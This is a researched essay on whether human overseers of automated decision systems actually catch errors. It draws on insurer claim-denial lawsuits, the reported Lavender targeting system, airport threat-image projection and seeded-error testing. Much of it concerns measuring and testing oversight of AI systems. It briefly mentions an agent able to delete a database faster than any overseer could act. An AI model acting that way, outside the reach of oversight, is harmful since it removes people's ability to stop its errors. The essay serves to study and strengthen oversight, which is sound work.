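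Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. At the end of March 2025, the judge let part of the case proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but kept claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by 29 October, and the trial was already scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. The rulings so far have settled which claims may proceed but have not decided how long the doctors spent on their reviews or whether those reviews were lawful.

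### Twenty seconds per target

A far graver dispute about brief checks concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as an AI system that had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One source said superiors constantly pressed officers to produce more targets.

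The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The two sides therefore disagree about both what the software does and how carefully people checked its output. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders don't have the time stamps or case files that could settle the matter. If the officers are right, more time alone would not have solved the problem, because confirming that a target is male can't reveal that the system has mistaken a civilian for a militant.

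### Targets that reward agreement

The 1.2-second figure comes from the Cigna case, not the suit against another American insurer, UnitedHealth, though some accounts merge the two. The UnitedHealth suit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for patients with Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people.

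The news site STAT investigated naviHealth in a 2023 series. According to the Online News Association's *Denied by AI*, which describes the series, the company set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and employees who didn't comply risked being fired. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the target had previously been 3%. When employees argued that a patient needed a longer stay, the company's physicians deferred to the algorithm.

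For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, staff could let one patient stay longer, but only by having others leave early. Either way, the target would penalise staff for disagreeing with the program even if they had all the time they needed.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. It says that only physicians deny care, after looking at the individual case and without relying on the program. Coordinators use the program to plan patients' discharge and to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay. Even on this account,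 a predicted stay that is too short could lead to an earlier review, and so to an earlier chance of denial, though the coordinator has the final say over the date.

The judge has allowed two contract claims to proceed over whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. These documents could show what happened to people who disagreed with the program, which a written policy can't. Under Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. That date may change because in September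 the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

An outsider without access to personnel files could compare the length of patients' stays with the program's predictions. Patients recover at different speeds, so if almost every stay ends on the predicted day, staff are probably following the prediction.

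Successful appeals are another sign, but a less specific one. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite government data from June 2024 showing that the company reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility admission denials that patients or their providers appealed. The letter also cites an earlier subcommittee finding that insurers' employees may have been under pressure to follow machine-generated recommendations, although the insurers insisted that humans made all final denials.

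The 99.7% figure is alarming and suggests that many of the original denials were wrong, but it is weak evidence about nH Predict. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal can bring in new documents. UnitedHealth also says its coordinators stopped using the program for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period the data cover.

### Extra work for disagreeing

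On the benefits office's old screen, a reviewer could approve a suspension by pressing Enter, but a rejection required a written reason and a supervisor's consent. Suppose each rejection took an extra 12 minutes. A reviewer who found six errors a day would spend 72 extra minutes on rejections, enough time to process 24 more files at the office's usual pace. That reviewer would miss the quota, while a colleague could meet it by approving everything.

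Poland's system for profiling unemployed people shows that staff may rarely use their power to disagree. From 2014, employment offices used a program to sort people into three categories after a computer-based interview. According to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, each question had a fixed list of answers, and the category determined what help a person could apply for. The program put 2% of people in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that profiling excluded many people from employment programmes and left them without a right of appeal.

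Clerks could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system. The reasons it suggested included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Clerks may also have checked the categories and found them nearly always right, or changed the result by choosing different answers during the interview, which wouldn't have counted as an override. Without appeals, outsiders couldn't easily tell which explanations were correct. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected that the rules on what data to collect were not in a statute.

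An outsider can learn more from an override rate if they also know how often the system is wrong. The benefits system makes 60 wrong recommendations a day. If reviewers reject only six of the 1,200 files, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors, even if every rejection is justified. Reviewers with a catch rate of 75% and a false override rate of 2% would reject about 68.

### Blame for overrides but not for approvals

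A manager can see when an overseer rejects an output and ask them to defend the decision, but if the overseer approves a wrong output, perhaps nobody will ever find out.

Suppose the benefits office investigates every rejection but learns of a wrong approval only if the claimant appeals, and reviewers get the same reprimand for either mistake. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's judgement, that the recommendation is wrong, and *d* the chance that a wrong approval comes to light. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding a reprimand will reject the recommendation when:

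*pd* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *d*)

If one claimant in 20 appeals, *d* is 0.05, and the reviewer will reject a recommendation only when more than 95% sure it is wrong. That threshold would be 50% if the office discovered every wrong approval, and 20% if the office also treated stopping a rightful payment as four times as bad as continuing a wrongful one. Most reviewers also care about claimants, but the office is asking them to act against their own interests.

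An outsider can look for this imbalance in the audit plan. If auditors examine a sample of rejections but no approvals, staff will soon learn that approving is safer for them. Disciplinary records may show the same pattern.

The blame can be just as lopsided after an accident. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". She compares the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where much of the blame fell on operators and pilots struggling with confusing equipment.

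The Uber crash in Tempe only partly fits her description. In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had far more control than a reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case, since she could have watched the road. But no court punished anyone for the company's safety failings, which the NTSB had criticised.

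### No power to pause the system

An overseer may be free to reject any single output but unable to stop the system from producing more. If a corrupted data file caused thousands of wrong suspensions, the benefits reviewers could only reject them one at a time while the queue kept growing, leaving less time for ordinary errors.

The power to pause is also of little use if the person who holds it is hard to reach. Suppose a supervisor notices the surge at 3 p.m. and the payment run closes at 4 p.m., but only the software supplier can stop outgoing decisions, and doing so takes 90 minutes. The supervisor then can't prevent the harm, even with an hour's warning.

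An outsider should ask who last paused the system, why, and how long it took. If nobody ever has, the system may have been reliable, or reviewers may be unable in practice to use their formal authority to pause it. The second explanation is more likely if a log shows reviewers correcting the same fault for weeks, with no pause and no change to the software.

### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

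Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a human overseer can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial systems by creating a false sense of security. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and that person then becomes responsible for faults that the agency and its supplier should have fixed.

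Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification before the agency could adopt the system.

The cases above support part of his argument. Cigna and UnitedHealth both answer their critics by saying that physicians review or make the denials. But if the critics are right, the failures came largely from working conditions that an employer can change, so they don't show that a person with enough time and good evidence would fail too.

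The strongest reply to Green is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for their decisions, though the experiments support this only under certain conditions. Where those conditions hold, making overseers responsible could improve oversight as well as provide someone to blame.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which aspect. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, didn't reduce these errors.

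A manager who holds reviewers accountable for how many files they clear shouldn't expect them to catch more errors. According to ProPublica, Cigna's scorecards measured output this way.

The professional pilots described earlier did not benefit significantly when experimenters made them accountable, perhaps because they already felt responsible for the aircraft. The students had no reason to care about a simulated flight until someone told them they would have to explain themselves. Benefits reviewers may fall somewhere between the two groups. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether the effect survives months of routine work.

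Psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision. People who know the audience's view tend to adopt it. A reviewer whose manager plainly wants approvals may therefore become less independent when the manager asks for more explanations.

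Accountability can partly answer Green's first objection if the organisation asks for accuracy and gives people the means to achieve it. It doesn't answer his second, because a careful overseer can still make an unjustified system look respectable. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a claimant's records match without considering whether the government should use the system.

### Staff for the work, or do less of it

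The first remedy is to set staffing from the time calculation, which showed that the benefits office needed 20 reviewers with the new screen and regular training. When caseloads rise, the office should hire more people or have the system issue fewer recommendations, rather than shorten the check. The experiments on time pressure give this remedy some support, since hurried people usually made less accurate decisions, but none tested a staffing change at a real workplace.

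Employers will object to the cost. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial manually would require many more medical directors and wouldn't be efficient. He may be right about cheap tests. Former executives also said that Cigna used to pay many small claims without review because that was cheaper than processing a denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars. An organisation that can't afford to check its refusals can refuse less often. If it automates them instead, it should say so and accept the legal consequences rather than have a doctor sign them.

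### Make yes and no equally easy

A rejection should take no more effort than an approval. Good general evidence shows that small differences in effort and presentation affect choices. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 datasets and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. The effect varied widely, and the studies covered choices such as organ donation and purchases, so the evidence for AI oversight is indirect.

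Making effort equal by adding work to approvals can take a lot of staff time. If reviewers spent 15 seconds giving a reason for each of 1,200 decisions a day, this would take five hours, and many of the reasons would soon be identical. It would be quicker to let reviewers choose a reason from a short list for either answer and have a senior caseworker examine a random sample of both. Sampling approvals would also correct the imbalance in blame, because a wrong approval could be found without an appeal.

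### Protect the right to stop

The AI Act will require deployers to give overseers authority, but a policy allowing any employee to stop the system isn't enough. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its workers had the authority to stop unsafe work, but federal investigators found that nobody used it despite several warning signs.

Toyota's factories give workers a more practical form of the authority to say no. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't solve it in time. Workers use the cord for everyday problems, so pulling it is not an accusation against management.

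The benefits office could give every reviewer a button that holds outgoing suspensions for an hour and alerts a supervisor. The reviewer would need a reason to suspect a fault, but not proof. A named manager would have to record why it was safe to restart, and nobody could punish a reviewer for an honest false alarm or count the lost hour against their output. The delay would usually do little harm, because correct suspensions would take effect only slightly later. Stopping may be dangerous in a hospital or an aircraft, so designers there first have to provide a safe state for the system to stop in.

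This remedy rests on industrial practice. Controlled experiments have not established that a protected right to stop makes overseers of AI intervene sooner.

### Let people report mistakes without punishment

Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew.

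The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system isn't entirely blame-free, because the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

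Denmark provides some evidence that protecting people from punishment encourages them to report. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an aviation safety working group, says Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before a law gave them this protection and 980 in the year after. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone. An organisation has to hear about a fault before it can fix it, but more reports don't prove that flying became safer.

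In the benefits office, a reviewer who realised they had approved a wrongful suspension could report it the same day, and the office could restore the payment before the claimant missed the rent. If the office reprimanded reviewers for such mistakes, the reviewer would do better to keep quiet and hope the claimant didn't appeal.

Managers can keep reporting blame-free and still hold reviewers accountable if they separate honest mistakes from neglect. For example, they could ask every reviewer to show that they had opened both identity records. They could then discipline someone who repeatedly approved files without opening the records, but not someone who compared them and still got the answer wrong.

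### Rotate who reviews and who investigates

Rotation does more than keep people alert. If one team always handles the same system, its members may come to see a low rejection rate as normal, and a manager can send disputed files to whoever objects least. The office could assign files at random and have reviewers take turns investigating appeals, where they would see the results of their colleagues' approvals. Random assignment would also make reviewers easier to compare, since a large difference in rejection rates would be unlikely to come from differences in their files.

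The case for rotation rests mostly on practice and common sense. The office should rotate only a few people at a time, so that someone who knows the system's usual faults is always on duty.

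## Testing whether the oversight works

Even if the benefits office hires enough reviewers, trains them and protects their right to say no, it may still not know how many wrongful suspensions they stop. Organisations that have to prove a person is in control usually produce the reviewer's name, a log of approvals and a low override rate, but this evidence can look much the same whether the reviewer examines cases carefully or not at all.

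A reviewer's name on a decision is the weakest proof that oversight works. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which covers recruitment, describes a hiring manager who "rubber-stamped" the rejection of candidates whom the software had rated red. The UK regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager approved them.

A log that records only the click adds little. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Many organisations could show that the override happened, but far fewer could show six months later what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation, or whether it was still possible to intervene.

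A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer isn't checking its output, and nobody can tell which without knowing how often the system is wrong. A higher rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching mistakes, since rejecting 47 files at random would stop only two or three of the 60 errors.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO thought monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement is a good reason to look more closely at a reviewer, but it doesn't prove neglect.

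### Four measures

Four measures give a better answer:

- Catch rate: the share of wrong outputs that the overseer stops.
- False override rate: the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects.
- Time per case: the time from opening a case to deciding it. The spread matters as well as the average, because an average of four minutes can hide a batch of ten-second approvals.
- Change: how far each of these figures moves over a shift and over several months.

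The catch rate means little without the false override rate, as a laboratory study of 71 professional airport screeners shows (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*). When half the images contained a threat instead of one in eight, the screeners found a larger share of the threats but also raised more false alarms. Buser concludes that they had become more willing to report a threat but no better at recognising one.

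Research on X-ray screening suggests roughly how the two rates move together:

z(catch rate) = *a* + 0.6 × z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, and *a* reflects how well the person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. A reviewer with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2% has an *a* of about 0.98. If that reviewer started rejecting more readily, raising the false override rate to 10%, the catch rate would rise to 58% with no gain in skill. The figure of 0.6 comes from X-ray images and may differ for benefits files.

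Buser's four-month field study shows why tests should also measure how performance changes over time. Twenty-two screeners inspected real baggage for up to an hour at a time. Within a session, their catch rate fell only when they were getting through images quickly, but they sent fewer bags for a manual search and decided faster as any session went on. Over the four months, their catch rate, the share of bags they rejected and their time per image all rose. A manager who saw only the catch rate would have concluded that the screeners were getting better, but they may have caught more partly because they rejected more bags. The season may also have affected the results, since passengers pack differently in summer.

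### Does the review do more good than harm?

Suppose a test of the office's ten original reviewers, at three minutes per file, finds a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%. Whether these reviewers are worth having depends on how often the system is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is:

net benefit = *hcW* − *fR*

*W* is the number of wrong recommendations, *R* is the number of correct ones, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false override rate. One wrongful suspension does as much harm as *h* wrongly continued payments.

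| Per day | System 5% wrong | System 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 12 |
| Wrongful suspensions stopped | 24 | 4.8 |
| Correct suspensions blocked | 22.8 | 23.8 |
| Net benefit if both mistakes cost the same | 1.2 | −19 |
| Net benefit if a wrongful suspension costs ten times as much | 217 | 24 |

If both mistakes cost the same, ten people working all day produce a net gain of about one payment. After the system improves, the same people do net harm, because they have fewer errors to catch and just as many correct recommendations to overturn by mistake. Review breaks even when the system is wrong 4.8% of the time.

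If wrongly losing a payment is ten times as bad as wrongly receiving one, the reviewers do a lot of good when 5% of recommendations are wrong and some good when 1% are. The break-even point falls to about 0.5%, or six wrong recommendations a day.

The figure of 24 is probably optimistic. People miss more errors when errors are rare, and if the catch rate fell to 20%, the benefit would disappear unless the reviewers also rejected fewer correct files. The table also leaves out the reviewers' pay. Together they work 60 hours a day, so at 1%, review would be worthwhile only if an hour of it cost less than 0.4 of a wrongly continued payment.

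The figure of ten is a judgement about claimants who can't pay the rent and public money that the office may not recover, so no test can supply it. The office should choose the figure and write it down before anyone sees the reviewers' results.

### How airports plant false threats

To measure its reviewers' catch rate, an office needs a set of known errors. It could look for errors the reviewers missed. If they catch 40% of errors, they approve about 1,153 files a day, of which 36 are wrong, so a senior caseworker would have to investigate about 32 approved files to find one error. At 30 minutes per file, finding 50 errors would take about 800 hours.

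Testing with seeded errors is much cheaper. A seeded error is a known wrong output that testers place harmlessly among real work to see whether the overseer stops it. Airports have done this with baggage for many years. Threat image projection software adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the same bag again without the added image, so the test doesn't let a real weapon through.

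Airports use the scores to decide who needs more training, and some also reward or penalise screeners. Until recently there was little evidence that the scores were meaningful. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

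Screeners who caught more of the projected threats also caught more of the real items. A score one standard deviation higher on the projected threats was associated with nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items on average, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Results on seeded errors can therefore show who is doing better and whether a team is improving, but they probably overstate the share of real errors people catch.

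### Seeding the benefits queue

The office could build its seeds from confirmed mistakes, changing names and details so that no real claimant appears in them. With the new screen, each of the 20 reviewers handles 60 files a day. If the office added 24 seeds a day, or 2% of the queue, each reviewer would see one or two. Checking them would take about 100 minutes of staff time a day in total.

Seeded errors have to contain evidence that a reviewer could use, so the office can seed identity errors but not outdated income records. If reviewers caught 90% of the seeded identity errors, they would be expected to catch about 40 of the 60 real errors a day, or 68%, so the office shouldn't report 90% as its overall catch rate.

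The main danger is that a seed affects a real payment. A program separate from the AI system should keep the list of seeds and remove them before the payment run, whatever the reviewer decided. It should also compare the number of seeds added with the number removed, and hold the run if they differ.

Spain's AI supervisor is more cautious. Its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, for use only in test environments because in a live system it could cause a real error. In one example, similar to the benefits office, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct range. Deployers would run such tests before launch and again as training.

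AESIA's rule makes sense for its other example, an insulin pump, because a seed that slipped through could kill someone. But people in a test environment know they are being tested, so the result shows whether they can find an error when they are trying, not whether they do so in routine work. Live seeds are better where the organisation can hold every output until it has removed them, as the benefits office can. Elsewhere, it has to use a copy of the system. Even then, it can hide which item is the seed, as Anthropic did when it changed one command in each of its 1,053 testers' sessions. The UK regulator, the ICO, leaves the choice open. *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider.

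Reviewers should know that seeds exist, as the airport screeners did, and should find out how they performed. This feedback is one of the main benefits of seeding, because most overseers rarely learn whether they were right. Airports give feedback immediately, but Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no projection. The benefits office could avoid this problem by giving feedback at the end of the day, with the two mismatched records side by side, and by treating every rejection as real until then.

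### How many seeds are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeds. The catch rate is 90%, but another 50 seeds might give a different answer. The Wilson formula, which suits small samples and rates close to 100%, gives a range for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the range is about 79% to 96%. At the top of that range reviewers miss one error in 25, and at the bottom they miss one in five. More seeds narrow it:

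| Seeds caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

The formula treats each seed as an independent trial. If a few reviewers account for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is larger.

Measuring a change in a rate takes more seeds than measuring the rate itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% in the first half of a shift to 80% in the second, the office needs about 200 seeds in each half, or 400 in total. At 24 a day, that takes 17 working days.

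Judging individuals takes longer still. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. At the European airport, about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. If a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended minimum is 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. A benefits reviewer who sees 1.2 seeds a day would need about four months to reach 100 and most of a working year to reach 214. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends pooling data over time and using a large, representative set of threats. The office can learn how its reviewers perform as a group within a few weeks, but it shouldn't discipline an individual for missing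 two seeds in a month.

The office can estimate the false override rate, which seeds don't measure, by having a senior caseworker investigate a sample of rejected files. Reviewers with the rates above reject about 47 files a day, and investigating 100 of them would take 50 hours. If 49 of the 100 rejections had blocked a correct suspension, the false override rate would be about 2%, with an interval of 1.6% to 2.4%. The European airport couldn't do the equivalent because its system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for reasons such as too much liquid.

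### Objections to seeded errors

One objection is that seeded errors don't look like real ones. Projected threats sometimes pass straight through the heel of a shoe, or sit at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search images that included 600 projected threats, about one in six of which had visible flaws. Odd angles made threats easier to find, while impossible positions had no clear effect. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the projected threats instead of 11.7%, so the flaws inflated detection scores only slightly.

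Flaws appeared in about 45% of projections onto loose items in a tray, but in only 7% of those onto bags. Testers can therefore avoid many flaws by choosing where to put a seed. In the benefits office, a giveaway might be a claimant with no old letters on file, or two people with the same name whose details differ more than those of real namesakes usually do. The office's equivalent of a covert test is to investigate a random sample of approved files in full and check whether the seeded tests overestimated how well the oversight works.

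Staff may also learn to recognise the seeds. At the European airport the catch rate rose over the four years, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Scores also became less useful as they approached the maximum, and the number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate nears 90%.

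A worse problem is that people may be warned about the tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested its screeners by having local role players carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners at most of them did worse. Officials had suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and the first results appeared to confirm this, according to Grover (2016), *Aviation Security*, testimony from the US Congress's audit agency. Defense Daily reported that a later audit found the TSA's separate inspections office produced good-quality results, while the division that ran the checkpoints still couldn't ensure the quality of its own. The manager whose reviewers are being tested should therefore not choose the seeds or know when they will appear.

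Tests can also lapse without anyone noticing. Grover found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no projected-threat results in the 2013 financial year. Officials attributed the missing data partly to new X-ray machines that couldn't run the software, and they had no process for checking that every airport had reported.

The hardest objection to answer is that seeds raise the apparent error rate. When errors seem more common, people look harder and reject more, so the test changes what it measures. Airports use seeds partly for this effect, because real bombs are so rare. In the benefits office the effect should be small, since 24 seeds a day would raise the share of wrong files from 5% to about 7%. But if a system is wrong once in a thousand cases, seeding 2% of files would make errors about 20 times as common, and nearly every error a reviewer came across would be fake.

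The measured catch rate therefore applies only while the office keeps seeding at about the same rate. Seeding may also make reviewers too suspicious. If it raised the false override rate from 2% to 3%, reviewers would block another 11 correct suspensions a day, which the office should count as a drawback of the test.

### Timed drills

Seeded test cases suit people who judge one output after another, but someone whose job is to take over or stop a system needs a drill, like the NRC's timed demonstrations in nuclear plants.

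The benefits office could run a copy of its system on the corrupted data file that produces 5,000 suspensions. An observer would time the response from when the first unusual figure appears on the supervisor's screen until somebody confirms that no more suspensions are going out. The observer would also time noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting separately, to find out where the delay is. Whoever is on duty would take part without warning, and some drills would take place at lunchtime or when the usual supervisor is on leave.

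Some drills should contain a harmless surge, such as the backlog after a public holiday, because a supervisor who stops the system every time would pass all the other drills.

A short run of successful drills is weak evidence of a low failure rate. After *n* drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. An office that passes twenty drills could still fail one time in seven, and it would need about 300 without a failure to show a rate below 1%. No office will run 300, so the time left at the end of each drill matters more than the number of successes. Suppose the payment run closes an hour after the first sign of trouble. If the slowest of ten drills took 35 minutes, the office has a margin of 25 minutes, but if the slowest took 58, the margin is only two minutes and the office was lucky to pass all ten.

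### What to write down

Under the ICO's audit guidance, organisations should have a written test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. They should also log overrides and the reasons for them, and report test results to senior managers.

AESIA's guide, which isn't legally binding, lists 32 documents. The deployer explains whether a person is in the loop or on the loop and sets out the procedures for that role. The provider describes how to interrupt the system and how the forced-error mode works. The system should record both the action it proposed and the action the person took, because nobody can calculate an override rate without both. But the list includes only a manual for the forced-error mode, not the results of using it, so an organisation could file all 32 documents without showing that its overseers had caught any errors.

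The template that Gaube and colleagues propose comes closer to covering results. For the task, it covers the system's known failure modes and how much discretion its users have. For each layer of oversight, it lists goals, measurable outcomes such as a lower error rate, who may halt the system, and how the monitoring tools could fail. It also covers which signals overseers watch, how often, and what rules they follow for decisions. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it revealed hidden dependencies and risks. They didn't test whether organisations that fill it in prevent more harm, and they write that methods for evaluating oversight still need to be developed.

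For each file, the benefits office should keep the two records as the reviewer saw them, the system's version and recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the times when the reviewer opened the file and made the decision, and whether the office could still have stopped the payment change. The software has to save these as the review happens, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

### Pass, fail and retest

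The office should set its limits before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever its reviewers achieve. No regulator has published figures for a job like this one, so these are examples:

| Measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on identity seeds | Whole 95% interval above 80% | Whole interval below 80% |
| False override rate | Whole 95% interval below 3% | Whole interval above 3% |
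| Time per case | At most 5% of decisions take under two minutes | More than 5% do |
| Change over a shift | Catch rate falls by less than 10 points | It falls by 10 points or more |
| Stopping drill | Every drill ends with at least 15 minutes to spare | Any drill misses the deadline |
| Seeds | None reaches the payment run | Any does |

A result between pass and fail means the office needs more data. Catching 45 of 50 seeds falls just short of passing because the interval starts at 79%, but catching 180 of 200 is a pass. At the limits for the first two measures, reviewers would stop 36 wrongful suspensions a day and block 34 correct ones. The office can defend that trade-off only if it considers a wrongful suspension much worse than blocking a correct one.

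If the reviewers fail the test, the office can't count them as a safeguard. It should send out fewer suspensions, find the cause and test again. The other measures can help find the cause. Errors missed in very quick decisions suggest haste, and those missed late in the shift suggest tiredness. If reviewers took their time and still missed the errors, the screen or the training may be at fault.

A pass shouldn't last for ever. The office should retest once a year, and sooner if:

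- the supplier changes the model or its sources of data;
- the system's error rate halves or doubles;
- the number of files per reviewer rises by more than a tenth;
- the office changes the screen, the targets or the way it handles mistakes;
- a quarter of the reviewers have joined since the last test;
- the override rate or the time per case shifts suddenly;
- an appeal reveals a kind of error that the seeds don't include.

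Cutting the system's error rate from 5% to 1% would help claimants, but it would also require a retest, because reviewers who did more good than harm before the upgrade may not do so after it.

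## What to do when no person can act in time

Better staffing, screens and training can't fix every failed test. If a software agent can delete a database in two seconds, its overseer won't have time to read the command first. In the benefits office, a reviewer can't tell from the file that an income record is out of date, however long they spend on it.

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't achievable. ONR's guidance on severe nuclear accidents is more definite. If a plant's owner can't back up a claim about what operators will do, the owner should change the plant or how it runs so that safety doesn't depend on the claim, or else limit the claim to what the evidence supports.

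For an AI system, that leaves six choices, which an organisation can combine:

| Choice | When it fits | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system or delay its effects | Waiting does little harm | Correct actions also come late | Nobody uses the extra time |
| Make actions reversible | Someone can restore the original state in full | Backups, compensation | Nobody notices the error in time to undo it |
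| Send only the gravest cases to a person | A few recognisable cases carry most of the harm | The rest go unchecked | A grave case looks ordinary in the data |
| Let an automatic safeguard act first and a person review afterwards | There is a clear danger signal and a safe state | False alarms interrupt correct work | The safeguard makes the same mistake as the system, or people override it |
| Narrow the use | Errors cluster in certain kinds of case | People do the excluded work | The limits loosen over time |
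| Do not deploy | The harm is grave and nothing else prevents it | The system's benefits | The old method may be worse |

### A ten-day delay

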